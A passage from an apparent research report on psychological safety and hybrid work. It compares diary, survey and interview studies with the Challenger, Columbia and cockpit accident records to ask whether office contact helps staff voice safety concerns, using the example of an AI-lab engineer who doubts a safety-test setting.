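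*Best of Both Worlds* (Decker, Butler and Meriac, 2025) compared in-person, remote and hybrid employees on outcomes that included neglect of work and reduced voice. Hybrid staff generally did best, which is hard to reconcile with the British report, in which they did worst.

### Voice and silence in recent research

No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to follow the same hybrid staff for months and cover both speaking up and staying silent. Manzoor, Akbar and colleagues reviewed 112 studies published since 2006 in *Psychological Safety in Software Engineering Teams* (2026) and called for more research that tracks teams over time. They also found little evidence on whether the many recommended ways of building psychological safety work or have lasting effects.

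The lack of data on silence is a particular problem. *Psychological Safety Framework in Pull-based Open Source Projects* (2025) describes earlier research on software professionals in which psychological safety was more strongly associated with less silence than with more speaking up, as Sherf and colleagues had found elsewhere. Chernoglazova's voice statements cover only speaking up and come from the 1998 questionnaire that mixes ideas with warnings.

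In January 2026, Dong and Xing published *How relationship-oriented behavior influences employee voice-silence conversion in cross-cultural virtual teams*, a survey of 342 people in 68 virtual teams across 23 countries. Where leaders were more considerate and supportive, team members leaned more towards speaking up than staying silent, and psychological safety accounted for part of the link. Leaders may therefore be able to encourage candour without an office. But every team was virtual, so the survey can't show whether the same leaders would have encouraged more candour in person.

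### The results side by side

Both diary studies found better results on office days, while surveys comparing different people had conflicting results. The diaries are better evidence about the effect of a day in the office because they compare the same person on different days, so a secure job or an outgoing personality can't explain the difference.

| Study | Sample | Comparison | Closest rung of the ladder | Result |
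|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chernoglazova | 50 New Zealand office workers | Same person's office and remote days | Asking a naive question; ideas are not on the ladder | Slightly lower on remote days, just missing the 5% standard |
| Chernoglazova | The same 50 people | People with more and fewer usual remote days | As above | More safety with more remote days; no clear difference in voice |
| *The hidden costs of hybrid working* | 112 UK hybrid workers | Same person's office and remote days | None; helping and creative behaviour | Lower on remote days |
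| O'Brien and colleagues | 81 US municipal staff | Remote and in-person work by people who had done both | Speaking up in general | No difference |
| Back and colleagues | 832 Finnish university staff | Hybrid and on-site staff | Admitting an error; raising problems | No overall difference; possible gains and losses by group |
| da Silva-Guimaraes and colleagues | 506 workers in Brazil | Remote, hybrid and in-person staff | Admitting an error; raising problems | Remote staff felt safest |
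| OPM | US federal staff, matched | Several levels of remote work | None; engagement and involvement | Remote staff more positive than on-site staff |
| British Psychological Society | 673 workers | Office, hybrid and home workers | Admitting an error | Office best, hybrid worst |
| SHRM | 3,952 US workers | On-site staff and everyone else | Admitting an error; asking for help | On-site staff felt less safe |

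Nearly all these results are self-reported. Someone who stopped raising problems long ago may not think of herself as silent. A good mood can also raise all of a person's ratings, so someone who enjoys seeing her colleagues might rate her own candour higher that evening without having said anything difficult.

The samples are self-selected because people choose jobs that allow remote work, often choose how much of it to do, and then decide whether to answer a survey about it. Chernoglazova found participants through personal contacts and an alumni group, and suspected that people who felt less safe had not taken part. At an AI lab, someone who is afraid to report a safety concern could well be afraid to answer a company questionnaire about that fear.

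The questions are the part of these studies furthest from the engineer's situation. She could be thinking of slow code reviews when she truthfully agrees that she is comfortable raising problems, and still say nothing about the filter. None of the statements quoted in these studies covers noticing something dangerous and keeping quiet about it. Such events may also be too rare to show up in a short diary. If each participant had one serious safety concern a year, 439 daily surveys would cover about two.

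## Interviews with engineering teams that split their week

In an interview, someone can explain why she kept a doubt to herself, which she can't do by choosing a rating on a seven-point scale. She can describe the question she put off or the criticism she deleted before sending. Tkalich and colleagues conducted the interviews most relevant to unplanned contact at a Norwegian software company, which they give the pseudonym SavingsBank. The advice to coordinate office days is based on those interviews.

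### Three teams at SavingsBank

SavingsBank, which is owned by an alliance of banks, had 24 software teams at two sites. Everyone started working from home in March 2020. Until restrictions ended in February 2022, the offices opened and closed as infections fell and rose, and were never more than 60% full. After that, the company expected teams to come in at least two days a week and let them pick the days.

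The study is based on 16 interviews. Six took place in February and March 2021 with members of three teams who were working from home, and six between November 2021 and January 2022, when people were splitting their week between home and the office. The other four were with the HR manager and the development manager, who each spoke to the researchers twice. The researchers also used the company's own surveys, attendance figures and strategy documents.

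None of the interviews took place while the whole company worked on site, so the accounts of office life come from memories of the time before March 2020 and from days in a partly empty building. Some participants had been on their team for only a few months and may never have seen the whole team in one room.

Tkalich and colleagues took four dimensions from Edmondson's questionnaire: whether people feel safe being honest, making mistakes and asking for help, and whether they value each other. The table summarizes their findings.

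| Dimension | Behaviour | In the office | At home while colleagues are in | Everyone at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Speaking in meetings | Easy to join in | People mostly listen | Harder to join in |
| Honesty | Criticising or disagreeing | Harder to say, but listeners take it less badly | People give and get little criticism | People say too little or too much |
| Honesty | Asking "stupid" questions | Easier, though others may overhear | People wait for an office day or drop the question | Harder, especially in group channels |
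| Mistakes | Showing unfinished work | Easy | People wait, or carry on without feedback | Less likely |
| Mistakes | Blaming others for errors | Doesn't happen | Doesn't happen | Doesn't happen |
| Help | Asking for help | Quick, and easy to chase up | People wait for an office day or a meeting | Harder, especially for new hires |
| Feeling valued | Giving praise | More frequent and more moving | Less frequent | Less frequent, often just an emoji |
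| Feeling valued | Belonging to the team | Stronger | Weaker, with a fear of missing out | Weaker, especially for new hires |

Most of the rows favour the office, and people mostly explained this by timing. In the office they could see whether a colleague was busy, get an answer in seconds and bring up an unanswered message at the coffee machine. From home they didn't know when an answer would come. One senior developer described colleagues who went silent for a couple of days and then returned "with a perfect answer with tons of details". For the engineer who doubts the filter, an answer like that on Friday would come after the model's release.

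A designer said that in meetings where some people were in the room and others on a screen, those on the screen became passive because "the activity in the room overruns what digital participants are saying". If most people at a release meeting sit around one table, someone who dials in may find it harder to object than if everyone had dialled in.

### Criticism and naive questions

Criticism is an exception to the main conclusion that spontaneous contact makes people feel safer. Participants found it harder to criticise someone face to face, although the person being criticised took it better. One designer said "the written format makes things ruder and more negative than meant". This is consistent with the résumé experiment, in which students softened bad news less by email than in person.

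Many people at SavingsBank dealt with this by following up written criticism with a conversation, which was easier to arrange in the office. The laboratory experiments didn't test that combination. The engineer could do the same by sending the test's author a short note that explains the problem, with the log attached, and then stopping by his desk to show that she isn't attacking him. The developers interviewed liked working this way, but they were discussing code and designs, and nobody checked whether the conversation weakened the criticism.

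When everyone was at home, some people withheld criticism and others gave too much of it. A survey that averaged the two could show no change, even if the people who went quiet had something important to say.

Naive questions were never easy to ask, because colleagues could overhear them in the office and the whole team could read them in a channel. New and inexperienced staff worried most, because a question might reveal what they didn't know. People found it easier to message one person privately and ask for a short call. One developer had made a point of asking such questions "as early as possible just to be less afraid". An engineer working from home could both contact a colleague privately and ask early.

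The researchers define honesty to include bringing up "problems and tough issues", but none of their examples involves telling a manager that a release should be delayed.

### Code review and post-mortems

Everyone the researchers interviewed said they weren't afraid of making mistakes, and where they worked made no difference. They largely credited two routines, pull requests and post-mortems. In a pull request, a developer submits a change to the code and colleagues review it before it goes live. If a fault slipped through review, one developer said, "no one becomes a scapegoat", because the reviewers had approved it too. A post-mortem is a meeting after a serious failure to work out what went wrong without looking for someone to blame. Teams discussed mistakes in the same way whether they held post-mortems in the office, online or with some people in each place.

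So admitting errors, one of the harder acts on the ladder, did not seem to depend on chance conversations. However, SavingsBank had made psychological safety a strategic aim before the pandemic, so its teams may have learned this habit in the office and taken it home. If so, a team that formed online might struggle to build it.

People at SavingsBank also felt that code review worked equally well remotely, but engineers at the online retailer received fewer review comments once they stopped sitting together. Both could be true, because reviewers may be just as forgiving from home and still comment less.

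A review routine could help the engineer more than friendly chats in the corridor would. If any change to a safety test's settings needed a colleague's approval, someone would have had to look at the extra filter before the test ran. Asking about it would be part of the reviewer's job, so it wouldn't take courage or a chance meeting. The routine fails if the lab doesn't treat test settings as code, or if the reviewer approves changes without reading them. A post-mortem would come too late for Thursday's release, but staff who have been through a fair one have a better reason to own up next time.

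### New hires who have met their team

One new developer at SavingsBank began to feel safer asking for help online after working alongside colleagues in person and chatting with them informally, but still took longer to ask from home than in the office. Magwentshu, Bosman and Chaacha (2026) heard something similar from one of the 11 South African bankers they interviewed for *Exploring psychological safety experiences of investment banking employees in hybrid work environments*. She said that relationships she had formed in the office helped her continue to feel safe after the move to hybrid work.

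If office contact works this way, much of its benefit would appear on home days. Someone who had met her colleagues would speak up more easily in both places, so a diary study comparing her office days with her home days would miss most of the improvement. The small differences between office and home days in the New Zealand diaries could then understate the effect of office contact over several months.

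Time in the job alone might have made asking easier. The developer had been there longer by the time they met the team, and had probably seen more questions answered kindly. To separate the effect of time from the effect of meeting the team, a researcher would need to compare new hires who had been in the job equally long but had spent different amounts of time with their team.

The engineer has been at her lab for four months. At 25% attendance, she would have spent about 22 days in the office by now, and the test's author would have been there on fewer of those days unless the two had planned it. If early contact matters most, a lab could ask teams to work in the office together for a new member's first few weeks and ask for less attendance afterwards.

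### Choosing office days together

Tkalich and colleagues distinguish two kinds of hybrid team. In misaligned teams, people decide for themselves, often on the day, whether to come in, while aligned teams agree on common office days.

When teammates came in on different days, those in the office talked, solved problems and celebrated without those at home, and rarely asked them for help spontaneously. The researchers concluded that hybrid work gives people in the office more chances to talk but can split a team into subgroups or isolate individuals, which reduces the whole team's psychological safety. Teams that came in on the same days had fewer of these difficulties and could still use their home days for quiet work.

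Working from home when the whole team is at home is therefore quite different from working from home when the others are together in the office. A diary that records only the respondent's location would not distinguish the two. A mild attendance rule that doesn't coordinate which days people come in might also leave an absent colleague less able to object than if the office were closed.

The evidence for shared days is thin, though. There were only three teams, so any comparison has a single team on at least one side, unless a team changed its habits during the study. Teams that agree on office days may also get on better to begin with. The advice makes sense, especially where attendance is so low that colleagues who chose their days separately would seldom meet, but SavingsBank didn't test it. The researchers also say they have "no golden rule" for how many office days are best.

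All 11 bankers said that being free to choose when and where they worked showed that their employer trusted them, while rigid rules felt like distrust. SavingsBank may have avoided that feeling of distrust by letting each team choose its own days. One of its developers moved to a team whose members had the same preferences, and the move worked out well. But if a lab sorted many people this way, its teams could see even less of each other.

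### Six student teams on Slack

SavingsBank's staff talked about remote work in general, including video meetings and calls. In *Two Sides to Every Story*, Naghshbandi, Ferguson and Olechowski (2025) asked specifically how Slack differs from talking in person. They studied six teams of 14 to 16 students at a US university, who had 12 weeks to design a new product and build a prototype. The teams met in person for three hours a week, with extra meetings when needed, and used Slack for everything else.

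The researchers interviewed 12 student leaders three weeks before the end of the course. Half managed the projects and half looked after relations within the team. They described four differences.

| Area | What leaders noticed on Slack | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | Most people said less and were harder to understand, though some said more | A message seemed to have "a larger weight than speaking" |
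| Cooperation | People were less helpful and doubted each other's effort | It was hard to tell whether someone asking for help had tried first |
| Culture | Talk was mostly about tasks and less sincere | Posting in the general channel felt like "a performance" |
| Learning | Criticism came late or not at all | A team approved a faulty diagram and found the error later |

Several of these worries are about the written record. One student didn't object to something because a search might have shown that he or she had done it too. Another asked a teammate to check a critical message before posting it, in case it sounded accusatory. The leader who described the faulty diagram thought problems had to come out in person, "whereas on Slack, people can just stand back".

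That last remark nearly describes the engineer's case. A test result appears in a channel, a few people react with a thumbs-up, and nobody has to admit that they haven't looked at the settings. In person, someone might at least have to answer "Did you check this?"

But meeting every week didn't get people to share everything. Seven of the 12 leaders described people who delayed sharing their thoughts or shared them only with teammates they were comfortable with. At an in-person meeting, one leader eventually made everybody spend five minutes writing out the team's problems anonymously. It took this planned exercise for some of them to complain about having had to do all the work on a Sunday night.

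These were students working for a grade, and the leaders were often describing other people's silence. A leader can see that a teammate isn't talking but has to guess whether she is afraid, is bored or has nothing to say. The researchers chose to interview leaders because they could see more of the team. That is reasonable for studying a team's climate but less so for learning what its quietest members hold back.

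### Scoring candour from chat logs

Naghshbandi and colleagues also tried to measure psychological safety from 38,232 messages in the teams' public channels. They took the three topics that leaders had mentioned most often in each of five areas, the fifth being leadership and status, and turned them into 15 indicators. A program recalculated each indicator every day from the previous week's messages. Teams sent an average of 381 messages a week.

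Most of the indicators combine several counts. To make the counts comparable, the program converts each one to its distance from the average in standard deviations, then takes the mean. For example, a team looks more open if it has more discussion threads, more replies and a shorter wait for the first reply. It looks more fearful if its messages are short, contain few words expressing certainty, and often use "I" but rarely "we" or "you".

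Turn-taking works differently. It uses the Gini coefficient, G, which economists use to measure inequality of income. If *n* people send *x*₁, *x*₂, ..., *x*ₙ messages, with an average of *m*, then

G = (sum of |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ| over all *i* and *j*) / (2*n*²*m*)

The score is the average of 1 − G for messages and 1 − G for words. In a hypothetical team of four people who send 10 messages each, all the differences are zero and the message score is 1. If one person sends 25 messages and the others send 5 each, the differences add up to 120. G is then 120 / (2 × 16 × 10) = 0.375, and the message score falls to 0.625.

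The person who sent 25 messages could be a bully or the engineer repeatedly asking why the filter was on. If she is the engineer, her team's turn-taking score would fall in the week the team most needed to hear from her. The fear indicator would similarly count a careful message such as "I may be misreading this, but I think the filter was on" as fearful, because it is short, contains "I" twice and expresses no certainty. It would count a confident message such as "We have checked everything and you can definitely ship" as safe.

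The indicators differed between teams, and one team had the lowest scores on nearly all of them. But the researchers warn that the indicators have not been validated, since nobody has yet compared them with what team members say about their own safety. The indicators also cover only public channels, so they miss doubts that someone confides to a friend in a private message or over lunch.

The researchers propose making people less cautious with threads that disappear after a discussion, leaving only a summary without names. That could work well for brainstorming. For a safety concern, it would remove the fear of a permanent record but also the proof of who raised the problem and when.

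### Audience and preparation

Fuchs and Reichel (2021), in *The Missing Spark of Digital Channels*, interviewed employees about speaking up informally through digital channels. The employees felt that a "missing spark" discouraged them, even though the technology was meant to imitate talking face to face. If so, a lab couldn't simply replace chance meetings in the corridor with random video chats. Their account concerns informal channels, however, and someone who finds an impromptu video chat flat may still be happy to raise a concern in a scheduled call with her manager.

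Hagelstein, Huber and Einwiller (2025), in *Psychological Safety in Workplace Communication*, found more favourable views of writing. They asked 56 employees of German and Austrian organisations to describe times they had felt safe or unsafe voicing a concern. The employees ranged from nurses to consultants and worked on site, from home or both. Email felt safe, presumably because people could choose their words, and some felt safe talking face to face. People tended to hold back criticism on platforms open to the whole organisation, such as Teams and Slack.

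That helps to explain why email can feel safe when Slack doesn't, although both leave a record. An email to one person has a small audience. SavingsBank's developers preferred private messages to the team channel, and the students were most guarded in the general channel. In all three studies, audience size seems to matter at least as much as whether the words are spoken or typed. "The bigger the team gets, the quieter I become," one of the 56 employees said. A small audience may be part of the appeal of a corridor chat, but a private message has a small audience too.

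People also felt safer when they could prepare. Hagelstein and colleagues combined their findings into a description of a safe conversation: a planned, in-person feedback meeting with a trusted counsellor of similar age and experience. Although this is a composite rather than a meeting anyone observed, it gives a lab a reason to consider regular private conversations before relying on chance ones.

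The same interviews suggest that the engineer's concern is hard to raise anywhere. Employees felt comfortable discussing a project's progress, but less comfortable discussing who was responsible for a mistake or expressing an opinion they thought few people shared. They also felt safer speaking about their own area of expertise, and the engineer didn't write the test. Some felt safe speaking up to friendly colleagues, but others feared that criticism would damage the friendship.

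*E‐voice in the digitalised workplace. Insights from an alternative organisation* draws on 20 interviews with members of a collective that was trying to create an inclusive place to talk online. Despite this aim, differences in power and knowledge, information overload and a lack of formal structure discouraged members from speaking up. Face-to-face conversations alongside the online ones helped. An informal lab that relies on Slack could have the same problems. Hierarchy also made the bankers hesitate, particularly junior staff, even though most of them were in the office three or four days a week.

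### What interviews can establish

Interviews are good evidence of how people explain their own reluctance to speak up. Without them, researchers would find it hard to learn that someone stayed silent on Slack because of an old message she had written, or that a new hire found it easier to ask for help online after a few informal talks. Researchers can also use such details to decide what to put in a survey.

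These interviews are poor evidence of how common any of this is. Naghshbandi and colleagues interviewed 12 leaders, and seven mentioned people holding back. Even if the researchers had picked the 12 at random from a large population, that result would be compatible with a true share of anywhere from about 32% to 81%. But the leaders volunteered, and some who didn't mention the problem may still have had it. Rare events are even harder to measure this way. If one employee in ten had kept quiet about something serious, a researcher who spoke to 12 employees at random would have a 28% chance of interviewing none of those who had (0.9^12). Anyone who had kept a secret from her manager might also keep it from a researcher who presents the findings to the company's leaders, as Tkalich and colleagues did.

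Interviews are no better at establishing causes. People may report asking fewer questions at home and blame distance, when they were also living through a pandemic, adjusting to new tools or working with new colleagues. They may also have picked up this belief from others, since by 2021 many people had heard that remote workers miss the coffee machine. *I miss those chance encounters*, by Kantola, Pajuoja and Vanharanta, appeared in October 2025, but its 25 interviews took place in 2021, when Finnish firms were still adapting. Participants found it much harder to make new connections while working remotely. The interviews were about innovation, so they show what people thought happened to ideas, and remote work may affect warnings differently.

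Larger or longer studies could settle some of this, but few exist. Manzoor and colleagues found that much of the research on software teams consists of interviews, case studies and conceptual work, and that relatively few studies use designs that can establish cause. They also identify a gap in research on virtual, distributed and hybrid teams, because studies usually treat the place of work as one background factor among many.

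Even the review's total of 112 studies overstates the size of the field, because the review accepted papers on psychological safety "and/or human factors", a much wider subject that includes communication, personality and workload. It also gives two different counts of the papers that propose ways to improve psychological safety, 44 in one place and 88 in another.

In the review, 22 studies support practices for leaders and organisations, 19 concern everyday trust and belonging, 18 concern working methods and roles, 16 concern feedback and training, and 9 concern stress and technology. SavingsBank's code reviews, post-mortems and weekly celebrations all fall into these categories. But the number of papers recommending a practice is weak evidence that it works, and Manzoor and colleagues point out that a team can adopt such routines superficially. For example, a team might hold a post-mortem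 when everybody already knows whom to blame.

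## Accident inquiries where warnings were raised or held back

Surveys and interviews rarely reach people while they are worried about a serious danger. Accident investigators start from the danger and trace who knew about it, whom they told and how. The inquiries into two lost space shuttles are especially useful because investigators reconstructed many of the conversations hour by hour and noted who was in the room and who was on the phone.

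### Challenger: an argument on mute

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart just after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets, which the contractor Morton Thiokol built. Thiokol's engineers had feared that cold would make the joint's rubber O-rings too stiff to seal it in time, and the forecast for the planned launch time was 26°F (-3°C).

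The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission on the Challenger accident, traced the Thiokol engineers' warning to a conversation at about 1 p.m. the day before the launch, when a NASA manager asked a Thiokol manager whether the company had any concerns about the cold. The Thiokol manager phoned Utah, engineers there held a meeting, and by 5:45 p.m. Thiokol was telling NASA by phone that the launch should wait. The Commission's chronology doesn't show whether anyone had planned the first conversation. If nobody had, unplanned contact led to the engineers' warning.

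The main teleconference started at 8:45 p.m. and was audio only. Of the 34 participants, 14 were at Thiokol in Utah, 15 at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters, and five at the launch site in Florida. Robert Lund, Thiokol's head of engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the lowest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project for NASA, disputed Thiokol's reading of the data. Thiokol then asked for a five-minute break from the call, which lasted about 30 minutes.

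The engineers in Utah argued with their managers face to face while the line was on mute. Arnold Thompson walked up the table and sketched the joint. Roger Boisjoly showed the managers photographs of soot that had blown past the O-rings on an earlier cold flight. Both men gave up when they saw that they weren't persuading the managers. The most senior manager, Jerald Mason, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers then decided to recommend a launch without polling the engineers.

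When Thiokol came back on the line, one of its managers read out the new recommendation. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody answered. People at the other two sites hadn't heard the off-line argument and couldn't see the engineers' faces, so they could easily take the silence for agreement. A shared room or even a video link might have helped. But Boisjoly could also have spoken into the phone. He testified that he had had his say, accepted management's right to decide and saw no point in doing more, so he seems to have kept quiet more because he thought objecting was futile than because he was afraid. In the essay *Ethical Decisions*, Boisjoly blames the off-line discussion for the decision to launch.

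Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, was in the room with Mulloy and Mulloy's boss, Stanley Reinartz. He argued with them during the break and again after the call ended. He said that if anything went wrong, he wouldn't want to explain the launch to a board of inquiry. They told him it wasn't his concern and that they would pass on his points in an advisory capacity. Around 11:30 p.m. they phoned Arnold Aldrich, the second-highest manager in the launch chain, and discussed the recovery ships and the ice on the pad but not the O-rings.

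McDonald may have been less clear on the teleconference itself. Mulloy and Hardy remembered him asking Thiokol to consider that the second O-ring was in position to seal, and Hardy took this as support for launching. McDonald also told the Presidential Commission that the data had not been totally conclusive.

At about 7 p.m., Reinartz and Mulloy discussed the concern with William Lucas, the director of Marshall, in his motel room. He asked them to keep him informed, and at 5 a.m. they told him that Thiokol and NASA had settled the matter. But Lucas was outside the launch chain and didn't pass the concern to anyone in it. Mulloy told the Presidential Commission that he had considered it an issue for his own level, and that they had resolved it. Talking informally with a powerful person can feel like reporting a problem, even if that person doesn't make the decision.

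Part of the failure began years before the accident. The Presidential Commission found that NASA minimised the joint's problems in management briefings and came to treat them as an acceptable risk. Mulloy had waived a formal restriction on launches for six flights in a row without the top two levels of management knowing. In the 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. After enough safe landings with damaged O-rings, people stopped seeing the damage as a warning. The engineer who doubts the filter could face something similar if her lab had already released three models after tests with odd settings.

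A second contractor gave a weaker warning that morning. Rockwell, which built the orbiter, worried that ice from the launch pad could damage it. The head of its shuttle division phoned from California and told his staff to make sure NASA knew Rockwell thought launching was unsafe. At the 9 a.m. meeting in Florida, his vice president recalled saying that Rockwell "cannot assure that it is safe to fly". Aldrich took this as a reservation, and the Presidential Commission agreed that the recommendation was ambiguous. The ice didn't cause the accident, but the warning had softened by the time the vice president gave it to NASA, Rockwell's customer, much as students softened bad news about a résumé when they had to say it aloud.

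### Columbia: three requests for a photograph

About 80 seconds after Columbia's launch on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam hit its left wing. The shuttle broke up on re-entry on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. During the flight, engineers and their managers asked three times for military pictures of the wing, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board.

| Date | Who asked whom | How | What followed |
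|---|---|---|---|
| 17 January | The head of the photo analysts asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager | In person | Hale called a military representative on 22 January |
| 21 January | A contractor's manager asked Lambert Austin, a NASA manager | By phone | Austin called the military the same day |
| 21 January | Rodney Rocha, co-leader of the engineers studying the strike, asked Paul Shack, an engineering manager | By email | Shack replied the next day that the shuttle programme wasn't asking for pictures |

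The spoken requests got further than the written one, partly because they bypassed the official route. This fits the experiments on asking in person, but three requests between different people are weak evidence. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, hadn't authorised the calls to the military. She asked several managers, but not the engineers studying the strike, whether they had a "requirement" for pictures. None of the managers did, and NASA withdrew the request within 90 minutes of making it.

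The engineers thought NASA had turned down their own request, and learned that only a "mandatory need" would change the decision. When the board later asked what that meant, most of them shrugged. They wanted pictures to find out how bad the damage was, but had to show that it was bad before they could get them. An engineer at an AI lab would be in the same position if she had to prove that a test run was faulty before she could get the new run she needed to prove it.

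NASA's procedures called for an official "Tiger Team" that would have reported to shuttle managers, but nobody gave the engineers' group that status. Without direction from those managers, the engineers sent their request through Rocha's engineering division, and the managers treated it as something engineers would like to have. According to NASA slides on the episode, the refusals confused the engineers and started "crazy rumors".

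On 22 January Rocha drafted an email calling the refusal wrong and "bordering on irresponsible". In it he reminded readers of the posters around NASA that read, "If it's not safe, say so". He addressed it to more than a dozen officials, according to the Los Angeles Times (2003), but never sent it. The board reports that he showed a printout to a colleague, and that he later explained he hadn't wanted to jump the chain of command. A NASA spokesman told the newspaper that Rocha had given the printout to a supervisor and didn't send the email because of its tone. In both accounts, he shared the warning with somebody nearby and it went no further. On 23 January a colleague in mission operations offered to try to get the pictures through her own channels. Rocha declined because he thought managers would refuse again without definitive data.

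Rocha did speak up. On 19 January he asked whether the crew would inspect the wing, and got no answer. He also argued in person with Calvin Schomburg, an expert on the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles, about whether the wing could burn through. On 26 January two Boeing analysts told him by phone that they were confident in their work. Reassured, he wrote to his managers that there was no safety issue. Checking a doubt with peers can remove it even when it is correct.

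### Who had the chairwoman's ear

Ham, Rocha, Shack and Schomburg all worked at the Johnson Space Center in Houston, so distance doesn't explain why the engineers' doubts didn't reach Ham. She did talk informally with Schomburg, but he reassured her. At a meeting on 24 January, Schomburg said he saw no safety problem, and Ham replied, "Same thing you told me about the other day in my office." He was not an expert on the carbon panels at the front of the wing, where the early analysis suggested the foam might have hit. Some people on the phone complained that they couldn't hear him, and Ham summed up his view for them.

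An hour before that meeting, so many engineers came to hear the damage analysis that they lined the hallway. They stressed how uncertain the analysis was. The manager who then briefed Ham's team brought no charts. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty" but said there was no sign of a burn-through, and nobody asked a technical question. The official minutes did not mention the foam.

Regular meetings might have helped more than chance ones. The rules required Ham's team to meet every day, but it met on only five days of the 16-day mission. Members of the engineers' group told the board they had expected peers and managers to ridicule them if they raised contrary views about safety. Working near colleagues doesn't protect anyone from ridicule and may make it harder to avoid.

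The people hearing the concerns also felt that little could be done. Ham told a meeting that there wasn't much anyone could do about the foam during the flight, and Schomburg told Rocha the same about severe tile damage. The board's chairman later disagreed. According to CBS News, he said NASA could have launched another shuttle, Atlantis, to rescue the crew if it had known early enough how bad the damage was.

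An engineer at NASA's Langley Research Center simulated landings with two flat tyres. He sent the favourable results to a wide group, including Rocha, but sent the most unfavourable scenario only to his managers and a few engineers in Houston. He had all the facts and an easy way to send them, so more contact alone wouldn't have solved this selective sharing.

### Warnings in the cockpit

Researchers call speaking up to prevent accidents and physical harm "safety voice". *Speaking up to prevent harm* (Noort, Reader and Gillespie, 2019) reviewed 48 articles on it and sorted 256 factors that might affect it. Across earlier studies, people raised about 44% of their concerns. Most of this research relies on interviews, surveys, imagined cases or simulations. In cockpits, where pilots sit within arm's reach of each other, recorders capture what they say.

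Noort, Reader and Gillespie then studied real crashes in *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents* (2021), analysing transcripts of 14,128 turns of speech by flight crew in 172 accidents between 1962 and 2018. Someone voiced a concern in all but two of the accidents.

One warning anywhere in a transcript was enough to count, so the result doesn't show that pilots raise nearly all their concerns. If a crew has eight separate concerns and a 44% chance of voicing each one, the chance that it gives at least one warning is 1 - 0.56^8, or about 99%. Pilots in a failing aircraft are also in danger, so they have a stronger reason to speak than the engineer does.

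The researchers scored the replies to each warning on a scale from -1 to 2, where -1 meant rejecting the warning, 0 ignoring it, 1 agreeing with it and 2 acting on it immediately. The average was 0.89. In 33 accidents, crew members repeatedly listened poorly. On one flight that stalled and crashed, the flight engineer warned twice about low airspeed while the others were looking for a light on the ground. Crews voiced fewer concerns where listening was worse, but listening accounted for only about 4% of the variation. In 82 accidents, every response was good and the aircraft still crashed, sometimes because the warning came too late or the crew couldn't fix the fault.

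Rank mattered even at that distance. Junior crew raised fewer concerns in countries where people more readily accept unequal power. With a 50-point rise on the index that Noort and colleagues used, the odds that a junior's remark was a warning fell by about a third. They also report that crews listened better to captains than to juniors, and that listening improved after airlines introduced teamwork training in the 1980s. Both claims need checking because the test statistics printed for them give p-values of roughly .25 and .20, while the paper reports .002 and below .001.

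Later research has focused on the listener. Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie (2025), in *Safety listening in high-risk situations*, distinguish listeners who act on a warning or try to make sense of it from those who dismiss it or engage only for show. The promise to pass on McDonald's concerns "in an advisory capacity" looks like engagement for show. Pandolfo (2025) analysed 412 incidents in a doctoral thesis, *Safety listening*, and found that good listening helped teams regain an accurate understanding of the situation, which made the incidents less severe.

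Jones, Blake and colleagues (2021) note in *Interventions promoting employee "speaking-up" within healthcare workplaces* that hospital managers often deal with concerns satisfactorily, but that some staff feel unable to speak up and others are ignored by colleagues when they do.

### Where each warning stopped

The table sets these cases against the steps from noticing a problem to getting someone with power to listen.

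| Who had the concern | Who was physically present | Where it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Thiokol's engineers | Their own managers | Hearing, when the managers overruled them; then futility, when they stayed quiet on the final call |
| McDonald | Two NASA managers | Hearing, since neither told Aldrich about the O-rings |
| Rockwell | The managers deciding on the launch | Hearing, after an ambiguous warning |
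| Rocha and his group | Ham, at the same centre | Deference, futility and some fear of ridicule; then hearing, when her team got a summary |
| The flight engineer | The rest of the crew | Hearing |

In every case in the table, concerns were not heard, even though someone who could act, or alert those who could, was close by. Those who failed to notice the danger were mainly managers who had grown used to O-ring damage and foam. Unplanned contact seems most useful for giving people an occasion to speak, and most people in these cases had already found one.

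In both shuttle cases, the people hearing the warnings had also reversed the burden of proof. Lund said that Thiokol normally had to show it was ready to fly, but that night "had to prove to them that we weren't ready". Columbia's engineers had to prove that the damage was dangerous. A rule that an unresolved doubt stops a launch would have helped both groups, wherever they worked. The launch director for Challenger testified that he wouldn't have launched if the written launch criteria had included the 53-degree limit.

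### Hindsight and missing successes

The warnings look clearer now than they did then. When NASA asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. Someone pointed out that soot had also blown past an O-ring on a flight launched at 75°F (24°C), which weakened the evidence that cold was the cause. Several officials testified that they would have stopped the launch if they had known about the objections. That may be true, but they testified after seven people had died, when it would have been hard to say anything else.

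Inquiries also leave out the warnings that worked. The day before Challenger's last flight, NASA called off the launch because of crosswinds, and no commission asked who had spoken up about the wind.

This limits what the inquiries can show about sharing an office. In an invented example, 100 dangerous faults arise at labs where engineers and managers sit together, and another 100 at labs where they don't. Warnings stop 90 of the first group and 70 of the second, and the rest become disasters. Investigators looking into the 10 disasters at the first labs would correctly conclude that sitting together isn't enough to prevent them all. To learn that it had prevented 20 others, they would also need to know how many faults each group of labs had caught.

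The cockpit study has the same gap. Airlines restrict access to their recordings of normal flights and close calls, so Noort and colleagues couldn't compare crews whose warnings failed with crews whose warnings prevented a crash.

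## How safety concerns have been raised inside AI labs

Nobody has investigated an AI lab as thoroughly as the shuttle inquiries investigated NASA, so there is no hour-by-hour account of who was in the room when someone raised a doubt. The record consists of open letters, resignations, company policies and what insiders have told interviewers and journalists. Most of it concerns the riskier ways of speaking up, such as going to a board or to the public, and very little concerns questions put to a colleague at the next desk.

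### A tester on Slack

The most complete account of a single safety concern comes from Nathan Labenz, who was an OpenAI customer, not an employee. In late 2022 he volunteered to test the company's unreleased GPT-4 model for safety problems. He describes what happened in *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, a 2025 episode of his podcast, The Cognitive Revolution.

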